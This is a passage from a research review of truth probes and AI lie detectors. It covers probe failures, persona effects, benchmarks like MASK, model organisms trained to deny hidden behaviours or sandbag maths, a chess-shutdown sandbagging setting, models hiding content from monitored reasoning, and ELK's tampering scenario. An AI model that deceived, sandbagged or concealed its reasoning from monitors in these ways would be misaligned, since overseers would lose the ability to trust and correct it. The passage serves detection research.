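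Ying and colleagues built conversations in which the user expects false claims, so a true statement violates the expectation and counts as a lie. A probe that tracks truth should rank these cases backwards, while one that tracks agreement with expectations should rank them correctly. Probes fitted on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55, which fits neither. Real probes probably pick up a mixture of properties, as in the simplified example with two weights.

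### Fitting again or keeping the old probe

To test whether training or a new prompt has changed a model's internal truth representation, researchers often fit a new probe in each condition and compare the scores. If the scores differ, either the activations or the probe may have changed.

To separate the two, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. New probes, each fitted under one of 14 wordings, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe fitted under a fifteenth wording and applied unchanged to the other 14 had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged probe both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

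The simplified example predicts this result. A small change in how the fitting divides the weight between two matching properties leaves the ally score unchanged and reverses the rival score. Anyone who saw only the fresh probes would have concluded that a prompt's wording can reverse the model's representation of truth.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer, though. Probes trained on the version with the flag in the prompt and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the version where a trained Gemma model had to infer the flag, while fresh probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before attributing a difference to the model.

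### Finding a character's opinion instead

A probe fitted without labels can't learn to match them, but it can still find a feature other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss used in Contrast-Consistent Search, and they also tested unsupervised probes in practice. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

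No real dataset looks like that, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural setup. They introduced an expert called Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and stated a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

The probes may have found something much simpler than what Alice believes. Each text ended with a proposed answer, so a probe could do equally well by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or each appeared once. Farquhar and colleagues point this out themselves.

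Their next experiment rules out that explanation. The model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. The last question included no opinion from Alice, so the probes had none to match. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies. Other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. A probe could still have produced these results by reversing its answer whenever the topic was a company, so the experiment doesn't prove that it read a character's belief.

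Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to outlast these particular methods. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements to a search wouldn't single out what the model itself takes to be true. This argument seems right about consistency alone. It is weaker against probes in general, because logistic regression with labels found the correct answers in the activations in all of their experiments, although other prominent properties may interfere more on hard tasks.

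### Information that the answer does not depend on

Even if a probe reads the truth, the model may not use the numbers that the probe reads. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers, p and q, both 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and computes the margin between TRUE and FALSE as 4p − 2. A probe that reads q is always right, but changing q has no effect on the answer because the margin depends only on p.

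A large network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer, for several reasons. Some activations are left over from an earlier step of the computation, and others are copies of the prompt. Information at one token also reaches the answer only if attention moves it there. In preliminary work from November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the prompt suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The researchers traced the failure to attention components that no longer attended to the correct option. Blocking the cause of this change in attention restored accuracy to 93%, so the information needed for the right answer was probably still available.

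To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can remove it from the activations. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each list h with

h′ = h − (h · d)d

For a true statement in the invented example, h is (1, 1). Removing the q direction, (0, 1), gives (1, 0), which leaves the margin at 2 and the answer as TRUE. Removing the p direction instead gives (0, 1), which changes the margin to −2 and the answer to FALSE. Before these removals, a probe reading either coordinate of h would have been perfectly accurate.

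If the model still gives the answer after the removal, one has to rule out that the procedure failed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a check of this kind for Minerva-7B. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the direction of the correct answer word eliminated the correct answer in 99 cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did so in three. The model still wrote well-formed sentences and failed only at the name, so the procedure had not just broken the model.

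Jayabahu tried the reverse intervention, adding a direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always deceived rivals. At the layers and strengths tested, the direction of the probe with an AUROC of 1.000 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive, the direction from the worse truth detector changed the answers more. Where the flag was 1, pushing along the ally-fitted direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, while the better probe's direction moved it only between 37% and 52%.

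A model that always gives rivals the opposite of the flag must use the flag somewhere. Most likely, the model had already worked out its reply before the intervention point, or used a different copy of the flag, and the better probe read a leftover copy. Stronger interventions did raise the share of truthful answers to 57% in a Qwen model. But these interventions pushed every conversation in the same direction, so even a large effect might have been a general bias toward answering 1.

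### A scholar from the year 1500

The flag is an artificial kind of truth, but Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, ran a similar test on beliefs about the world. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) had to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, they accepted as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probe readings on these statements also shifted toward "true".

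The readings and the answers moved together, so Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the answers by changing the truth representation. Removing the truth directions shrank the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised the share of period falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The probe therefore predicted the answers well but captured little of what caused them. Ghosh suggests that another feature, which the persona also activates, causes most of the effect at the answer position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

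Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these models but less confident of the mechanism, and used only linear probes. A model might contain several copies of a verdict, or represent it in a form that survives the removal of a few directions. The small reduction is therefore good evidence that the answers don't depend much on these particular directions, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on any representation of truth.

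*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* seems at first to report the opposite. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in the voice of historical figures. The model took on the characters' identities in 98% of tests, but the probe's score for falsehoods from the character's own time rose by only 0.05. On this scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They conclude that such role-play is shallow.

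The two results can be reconciled if the answers hardly depend on the truth direction, because a persona can then change the answers a great deal while the readings move only a little. In the second study, too, the persona affected the readings. Every method of inducing a persona lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods that the character would have believed than for falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

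The same study also suggests that a larger rise in the probe's score need not come with greater commitment to a false claim. A more thorough form of character training raised the score for period falsehoods by 0.124, and the model stood by such claims 62% of the time when challenged. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, raised the score for claims such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28, but these models stood by their false claims 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the claims were different.

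If a model playing a persona calls an old falsehood true and the probe's reading shifts the same way, comparing the two may not reveal the error. Their agreement doesn't independently confirm the answer, because the persona may have influenced each separately.

An accurate probe can be enough to check whether a step in a proof is valid, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Finding out whether the model is lying also requires evidence that it uses this information, because a model is lying only if its own judgment about what is true partly shapes what it says.

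### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein combine these concerns in four standards for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), none of which is enough alone.

Accuracy matters because attributing beliefs to a model is supposed to help explain its success. If a model performed well even though an internal tag was mostly wrong, something else would have to explain its performance. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder topics, such as monetary policy, for later.

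Ordinary truth probes do well on the obvious things, at least for simple facts in capable models. But we can test the standard only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe that tracked "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community" would score just as well. Jayabahu's ally conversations are a small, exact example of this problem.

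Herrmann and Levinstein use "coherence" to mean that a probe's reading should respect logic, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. Truth probes have a mixed record on coherence, as their results on negated statements and paraphrases showed.

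Coherence is a practical test because researchers can apply it without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. In the earlier example, the probe gave the disputed proof step a probability of 0.12, so it should give the step's negation about 0.88. If it gave both 0.12, its low reading for the step would be very weak evidence that the step is wrong. Readings that added up to 1 would be only mildly reassuring, because they would also do so if the probe were reading the opinions of a consistent character.

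Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic standard. A model might track truth differently for every subject and still in some sense have beliefs, but people could not read those beliefs on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction whose sign flips from one subject to another as two methods. If the same rule applies to contexts, the last-layer probes that were right about allies and reversed about rivals fall far short of uniformity. Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations succeeds, but it covers only simple statements, and transfer to longer reasoning and to answers that please the user is much weaker. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods could improve this.

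The case for truth probes is weakest on the last standard, use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE, which is a much narrower effect. Ghosh's results suggest that even these labels can depend mostly on something other than the truth representation when a persona is involved.

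Testing whether the model uses the representation is also difficult in principle. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would give different answers. Researchers can't say exactly how an answer should change when a belief changes unless they know what else the model is computing. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that nobody yet has a comprehensive test.

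The standards leave open whether a model's beliefs should be stable over a conversation, and the persona experiments make this question more pressing. If a probe's reading changes when a model is told that it is a scholar from 1500, the current standards don't determine whether the model has briefly taken on different beliefs or the probe reads what a character would accept.

### An argument from Tarski's theorem

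Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe of any kind can capture truth in general. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which holds that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. English can describe a truth probe and its outputs, so one can give the probe this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

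If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. A more complicated classifier would have the same problem, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the probe is linear.

Jansma tried this on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, fitted on 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, but its scores on sentences like the one above were erratic. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English" as true, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

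Allowing degrees of truth helps only a little. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of 0.5, because its score x should equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so the score should be 1, and any score of 0.5 or more makes it false, so the score should be 0.

The argument is valid, but it proves only that every probe makes at least one mistake, on a sentence built from that probe's own output. It shows very little about the probe's accuracy on ordinary statements, such as that Paris is in France or that a given function is bounded. The same reasoning applies to any other judge. A mathematician who has to answer true or false to "This mathematician will judge this sentence false" will be wrong either way, but that is no reason to trust the mathematician's verdict on a proof any less.

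A probe with a fixed cut-off is a definite calculation, so one can run it, see what it outputs, and then work out whether the sentence was true. The probe gets the sentence wrong, but there is no real paradox.

The theorem applies to arithmetic even when the statements don't mention a probe, because no computer program can correctly label every statement of arithmetic as true or false. But a statement that the probe mislabels, if built by Tarski's method, would have to encode the whole calculation in arithmetic, including the model's billions of weights. It would probably be far too long for the model to process, and it wouldn't resemble a step in anyone's proof.

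Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases but objects to treating them as oracles. The objection is fair, though Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standard of accuracy doesn't require an oracle. It covers only questions on which we can expect the model to be right, so a probe could meet it while failing on every sentence about itself.

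## Tests on models that state what they do not believe

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers they know are lies. Most researchers define a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, though in everyday use the word also implies an intention to deceive. A model that is sincerely mistaken is not lying, and neither is one whose answer differs from a probe's reading because of a biased cut-off or a guess.

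Labelling an answer as a lie requires knowing what the model believed when it answered, which is what the detector is meant to determine. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes this as a form of circularity. Testers can only use lies that some method already detects in at least one setting, and these may be easier than usual for other methods to detect too.

Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, might now represent it as green, or might just have learned to output "green" after certain questions. It is lying only in the first case, but it gives the same answer in all three. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases by reading the model's activations, but testing a truth probe against labels from another internal reading would show only that the two readings agree.

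### Asking first without pressure

Tests usually get around this problem as the MASK benchmark does, by comparing a model's neutral replies with its answer under pressure. Ren and colleagues built each of the benchmark's 1,500 cases around a statement with a blank in it, such as one giving the US poverty rate in 2020. For yes-or-no statements, they add two indirect questions to the neutral ones. A second model fills in the blank from each reply, and a program compares the results. An evasive reply under pressure doesn't count as a lie.

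People who labelled 150 of the examples by hand agreed with this procedure 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure to lie. The model's own report matched the benchmark's label for 83.6% of the answers labelled clearly honest or clearly a lie. These checks support the labels fairly well, although both use only the model's outputs.

The method also assumes that the model believes the same thing both times. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by leaving out obviously fictional prompts and prompts that claim to present new evidence, which might change the model's view. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that these precautions are not enough.

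### Reflexes, characters and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues are interested in strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Much deceptive behavior is simpler. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on an expectation about the opponent's beliefs and would play differently if the opponent clearly weren't fooled. The dog's owner could test for this by looking skeptical. If the dog keeps whining, the behavior is probably a habit.

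A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably acting from habit rather than deceiving strategically. Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of criticizing certain applicants. Without further experiments, nobody can say whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries.

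Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that writes a false statement into a fictional scene may not be lying, just as a novelist isn't. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, who has to tell the President whether they are secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were secure, but it did so in a scene where the agent snaps to attention and speaks in a steady voice. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet prompts like these in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have raised this suspicion, but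 Gemini wrote the stage directions in the secret agent scene without being asked any such question.

A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this lasting effect. When Gemini was playing a MASK character, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A tester who had first asked the model its name without the Qwen prompt would count "I am Qwen" as a lie, even though the model may have accepted what it was told.

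Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In ordinary conversation, a model also takes no actions apart from its words, so researchers cannot compare what it says with what it does. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use tools or write software might provide better evidence, although their behavior also has more possible explanations.

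Some of these objections matter more than others when comparing a model's answers with internal readings. A detector that catches false answers given by reflex would be useful to someone checking whether a proof step is valid, provided the model represents those answers as false. The objection about changed beliefs is more serious, because it casts doubt on the labels even when the only goal is to detect statements the model takes to be false. Smith and colleagues agree that examples of such statements should be easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, but they expect all three problems to arise with these examples too.

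### An early success and a broader test

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on pairs of activations that differed in whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the cut-off should be the average score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the cut-off corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. That would still be impressive at a 1% false-alarm rate, but role-play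 is where it is least clear that the model is lying at all.

*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced later that year, covers both models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of this type and a detector based on output scores both scored near chance in many of its settings.

Some of these failures may come from how the benchmark labels lies. In one part of it, the user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology and adds that the right answer will help build a weapon. If the model gives a wrong answer here but the right one elsewhere, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately obstructing the plan, which is closer to refusing than to deceiving.

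The answer key for these questions is also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had a model check it for Llama 3.3 70B's responses, and the model disagreed with the key on 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the checking model was right, many of the supposed lies were correct answers, and a detector would be wrongly marked down for not flagging them.

### Thirteen models trained to deny what they know

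Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published their study in June 2026. They first reviewed seven families of model organisms from earlier studies and found that most offered little evidence of a belief behind the behavior. One organism was supposed to treat every user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. But on new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed 23% of the time that the user was a man.

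Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a poor choice because its reports about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model about four hidden behaviors it had never been trained to show, and it claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues first collected lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They took quiz questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. The prompts that encouraged lying included pressure, role-play and plain instructions to lie, and half of them also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of the role-play prompts may have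 changed what the models took to be true, so they use this set mainly to compare detectors with each other.

They then trained model organisms with seven hidden behaviors. One organism invents citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately does badly on math questions in English, and two assume that the user is a man or a woman. Each states its behavior in its written reasoning and denies it in its reply. They used two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and dropped one combination of behavior and model that did not lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

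To make an organism, they wrote instructions describing the behavior and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under those instructions, along with ordinary quiz questions. Another model lightly edited the responses, and they then trained the base model to produce the edited responses without the instructions.

In the tests, the researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the reasoning as well as the replies, so the reasoning might also have been a reflex. They therefore gave some of the organisms new tasks where the belief was relevant but the question did not ask about it. One task was translating a message about a trip to the bakery into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organism that assumes the user is a woman chose the feminine "allée" and explained in its reasoning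 that it did so because of the user's gender. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information.

The organisms based on Qwen 3.5 used what they had learned about the user's gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about doing badly. These results are much better evidence of a belief than most earlier organisms provide. A model can often complete the gender tasks acceptably without considering the user's gender, so 60% is not as low a rate as it may sound.

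Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. One is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the tested model's written reasoning and the whole conversation except the system prompt, where any instructions to lie would be. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averages its scores over the tokens of the reply. For the new Did-You-Lie probe, the tester asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. The training examples include lies that the model then admitted and lies that it then denied, so the probe can't rely on the answer word alone.

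The last detector uses logit margins instead of activations. After the suspect reply, the tester asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier checks the 50 margins for a pattern. Cooney and colleagues fitted this classifier and both probes separately for each model they tested, and set the cut-offs so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

On lies that came from prompts, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the trained organisms, every detector except the judge did much worse. These are the medians:

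| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. It had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two base models.

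Much of the Apollo probe's fall in balanced accuracy comes from its cut-off. A probe that caught 5% of lies and flagged 1% of honest answers, for example, would score 0.52. The Apollo probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so a lower cut-off might have caught many more lies. But choosing that cut-off would take labelled lies from the same model, which an auditor wouldn't have. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC, meaning it ranks answers no better overall, so its advantage seems to come from a cut-off that carries over better.

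The three detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt to Qwen 3.5 27B, which then told the same lies without the special training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused the probe's failure on the organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie even when it came from a prompt. A model that denies knowing something about the user may look quite different internally from one that gets a quiz question wrong on purpose.

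Cooney and colleagues fitted one probe to tell honest from deceptive instructions and the other to tell lies from honest answers. Neither is strictly a truth probe, which tells true statements from false ones regardless of who makes them. The results therefore don't directly show how a truth probe would have done on the same organisms. But they show that a detector can work well on lies produced by a prompt and poorly on lies produced by training, which are the ones the comparison is meant to find.

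Cooney and colleagues point out that the judge's score of 0.82 is partly due to how they chose the organisms. They kept cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, then tested a judge that reads the reasoning. The same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. A moderate signal is enough for that, even if the detector responds to misbehavior in general rather than to lying specifically, because auditors can combine it with other evidence.

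The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. For example, it might support the claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Such evidence could be more valuable than observing behavior, because one dangerous action might be a mistake that the model won't repeat, but a model that also has a harmful goal is likely to try again.

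They conclude that current methods are far from meeting the strong hope, but that the weak one remains plausible. Even on prompted lies, the best detector apart from the judge reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested. Their tests were also fairly easy for the detectors, because nobody had trained the organisms to evade them. Using an internal reading to overrule an answer that no person can check would require something close to the strong hope, since there would be little other evidence to combine with the reading.

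Cooney and colleagues suggest training the detectors on many different model organisms and using activations from more than one layer. They also doubt whether work on lie detection deserves priority over auditing in general. A model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, in which case even an honest report would not reveal it.

### Less to read in the written reasoning

The best detector in these tests depends on models writing down what they are doing, which models increasingly don't need to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

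*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the earlier models that AISI had tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult for them. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

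This strengthens the case for reading activations, because the text now shows less of the model's reasoning. But it also makes activation-based detectors harder to validate. Cooney and colleagues relied on written reasoning to show that their organisms were lying, and future organisms may not provide it. Smith and colleagues warned about a related problem in 2025. If the model spells out every labelled lie in its reasoning, a detector can score well by recognizing that it has done so, and may then miss lies that the model keeps out of its reasoning.

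### Lies of a kind the detector has not seen

A detector trained on some kinds of lie may not work on others. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using models that read a transcript and judge whether the assistant in it lied. These detectors don't probe activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about truth probes. But Hopkins and colleagues had the same difficulties with labels, and their detectors were trained on large and varied data.

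Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, they told the model in the prompt that it would be shut down if its chess rating rose too high, and the model then chose a bad move and defended it. In others, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion or contradicted a fact they had stated correctly before. As in MASK, the researchers asked a neutral question before applying pressure. They then had GPT-5 review each candidate lie with full information about the case. The review changed about a quarter of the labels, and the researchers say they find even the revised labels hard to trust.

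The detectors were versions of Gemma 3 trained to answer whether the assistant had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Training on a wider mixture of lies didn't help. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training, which suggests that a sufficiently capable reader could detect most of these lies from the transcript.

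The detectors transferred best between similar settings. One trained on cases where a model denied an ability also worked on the chess cases, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors had probably learned features of particular settings instead of features common to lies.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. Two come from Smith and colleagues, who suggest that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes and that some prompts may change what the model takes to be true. The third is that a model may misdescribe its reasoning without concealing anything. In their example, the prompt contains solved questions with a star marking each correct answer. The model then chooses a starred but wrong answer to a new question and justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues count this as a lie about the model's reasoning, but the part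 of the computation that writes the justification may have no access to the star's effect. In that case the model is making up a plausible reason, and a detector built from the same model has no hidden knowledge to find.

If that is right, the failures reflect problems with the category "lie" as much as with the detectors, because a model may produce the behaviors people group together as lies through unrelated processes. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that probes can generalize only if something consistent happens inside a model whenever it lies, and they expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. A truth probe has a better chance here than a lie detector because it needs only a consistent representation of whether a statement is true.

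### Misleading without saying anything false

Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector that flags statements a model believes are false would also catch every case of strategic deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes this, because people often deceive each other with true statements. In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

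Berger first tested whether small models can choose statements that mislead without being false. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about how manta rays move, the misleading option was that they appear to fly through their surroundings. When instructed to deceive without lying and given two worked examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading option 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, which is below chance. The results show that two of the three models can tell the options apart, though choosing from a list on request is very different from planning to mislead someone.

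Berger then fitted truth probes for each model on about 6,000 true and false statements and applied them to the three kinds of answer. One probe for each model was fitted and tested on bare statements, and another on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the share of answers that each probe classified as false:

| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
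|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, bare statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma, bare statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With bare statements, the probes flagged far fewer misleading truths than lies. This is close to the right behavior, since a truth probe should ideally flag no misleading truths. With dialogues, they flagged more of the misleading truths and fewer of the honest answers. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have detected deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

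A simpler possibility is that a probe fitted on dialogues learns to flag replies that fit the question badly, since many of the misleading options don't answer the question. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading option describes the prey of African predators. Such a probe would also flag a harmless change of subject, but Berger did not include any such harmless replies for comparison. The models also processed answers that Berger supplied, so the probes measured how a model represents a misleading statement, not what happens when it sets out to mislead.

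Even a perfect truth probe would miss answers that are true but misleading. For example, a user might ask whether a disputed proof step is valid, and the model might reply that the same step appears in a respected textbook. If the textbook does contain the step, the probe's reading will match the stated answer, but the user may still wrongly conclude that the step is valid. Berger proposes also probing for what the model represents the listener as believing, so that auditors could look for replies that the model represents as leaving the listener with a false belief. Other researchers have found representations of other people's beliefs in language models, but Berger did not test whether a probe for them would catch misleading answers.

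## How disagreement could reveal wrong generalization

As Friedl and colleagues argued, the rules "say what is true" and "say what an evaluator would accept" can earn the same reward in training. Suppose developers train a model to judge proof steps, using 1,000 steps that human evaluators have labelled valid or invalid. If every label is right, both rules give answers that match all 1,000 labels.

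Suppose the model is then given 100 harder steps, 20 of which the evaluators would misjudge. The rules "say what is true" and "say what an evaluator would accept" give the same answers on 80 steps and opposite answers on the other 20, where the evaluators would mark the true answer as wrong. Mistakes in the training labels make training favor the second rule. If 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the first rule matches only 970 of them, while the second can match all 1,000.

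A model that learns the evaluator's rule when its developers intended the honest one is a case of wrong generalization.

### The guarded diamond

The best-known account of the two rules is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the video. One plan might keep the diamond safe and another might replace it with a convincing fake, but both videos would show a diamond.

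When a plan involves tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that receives the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure what happened.

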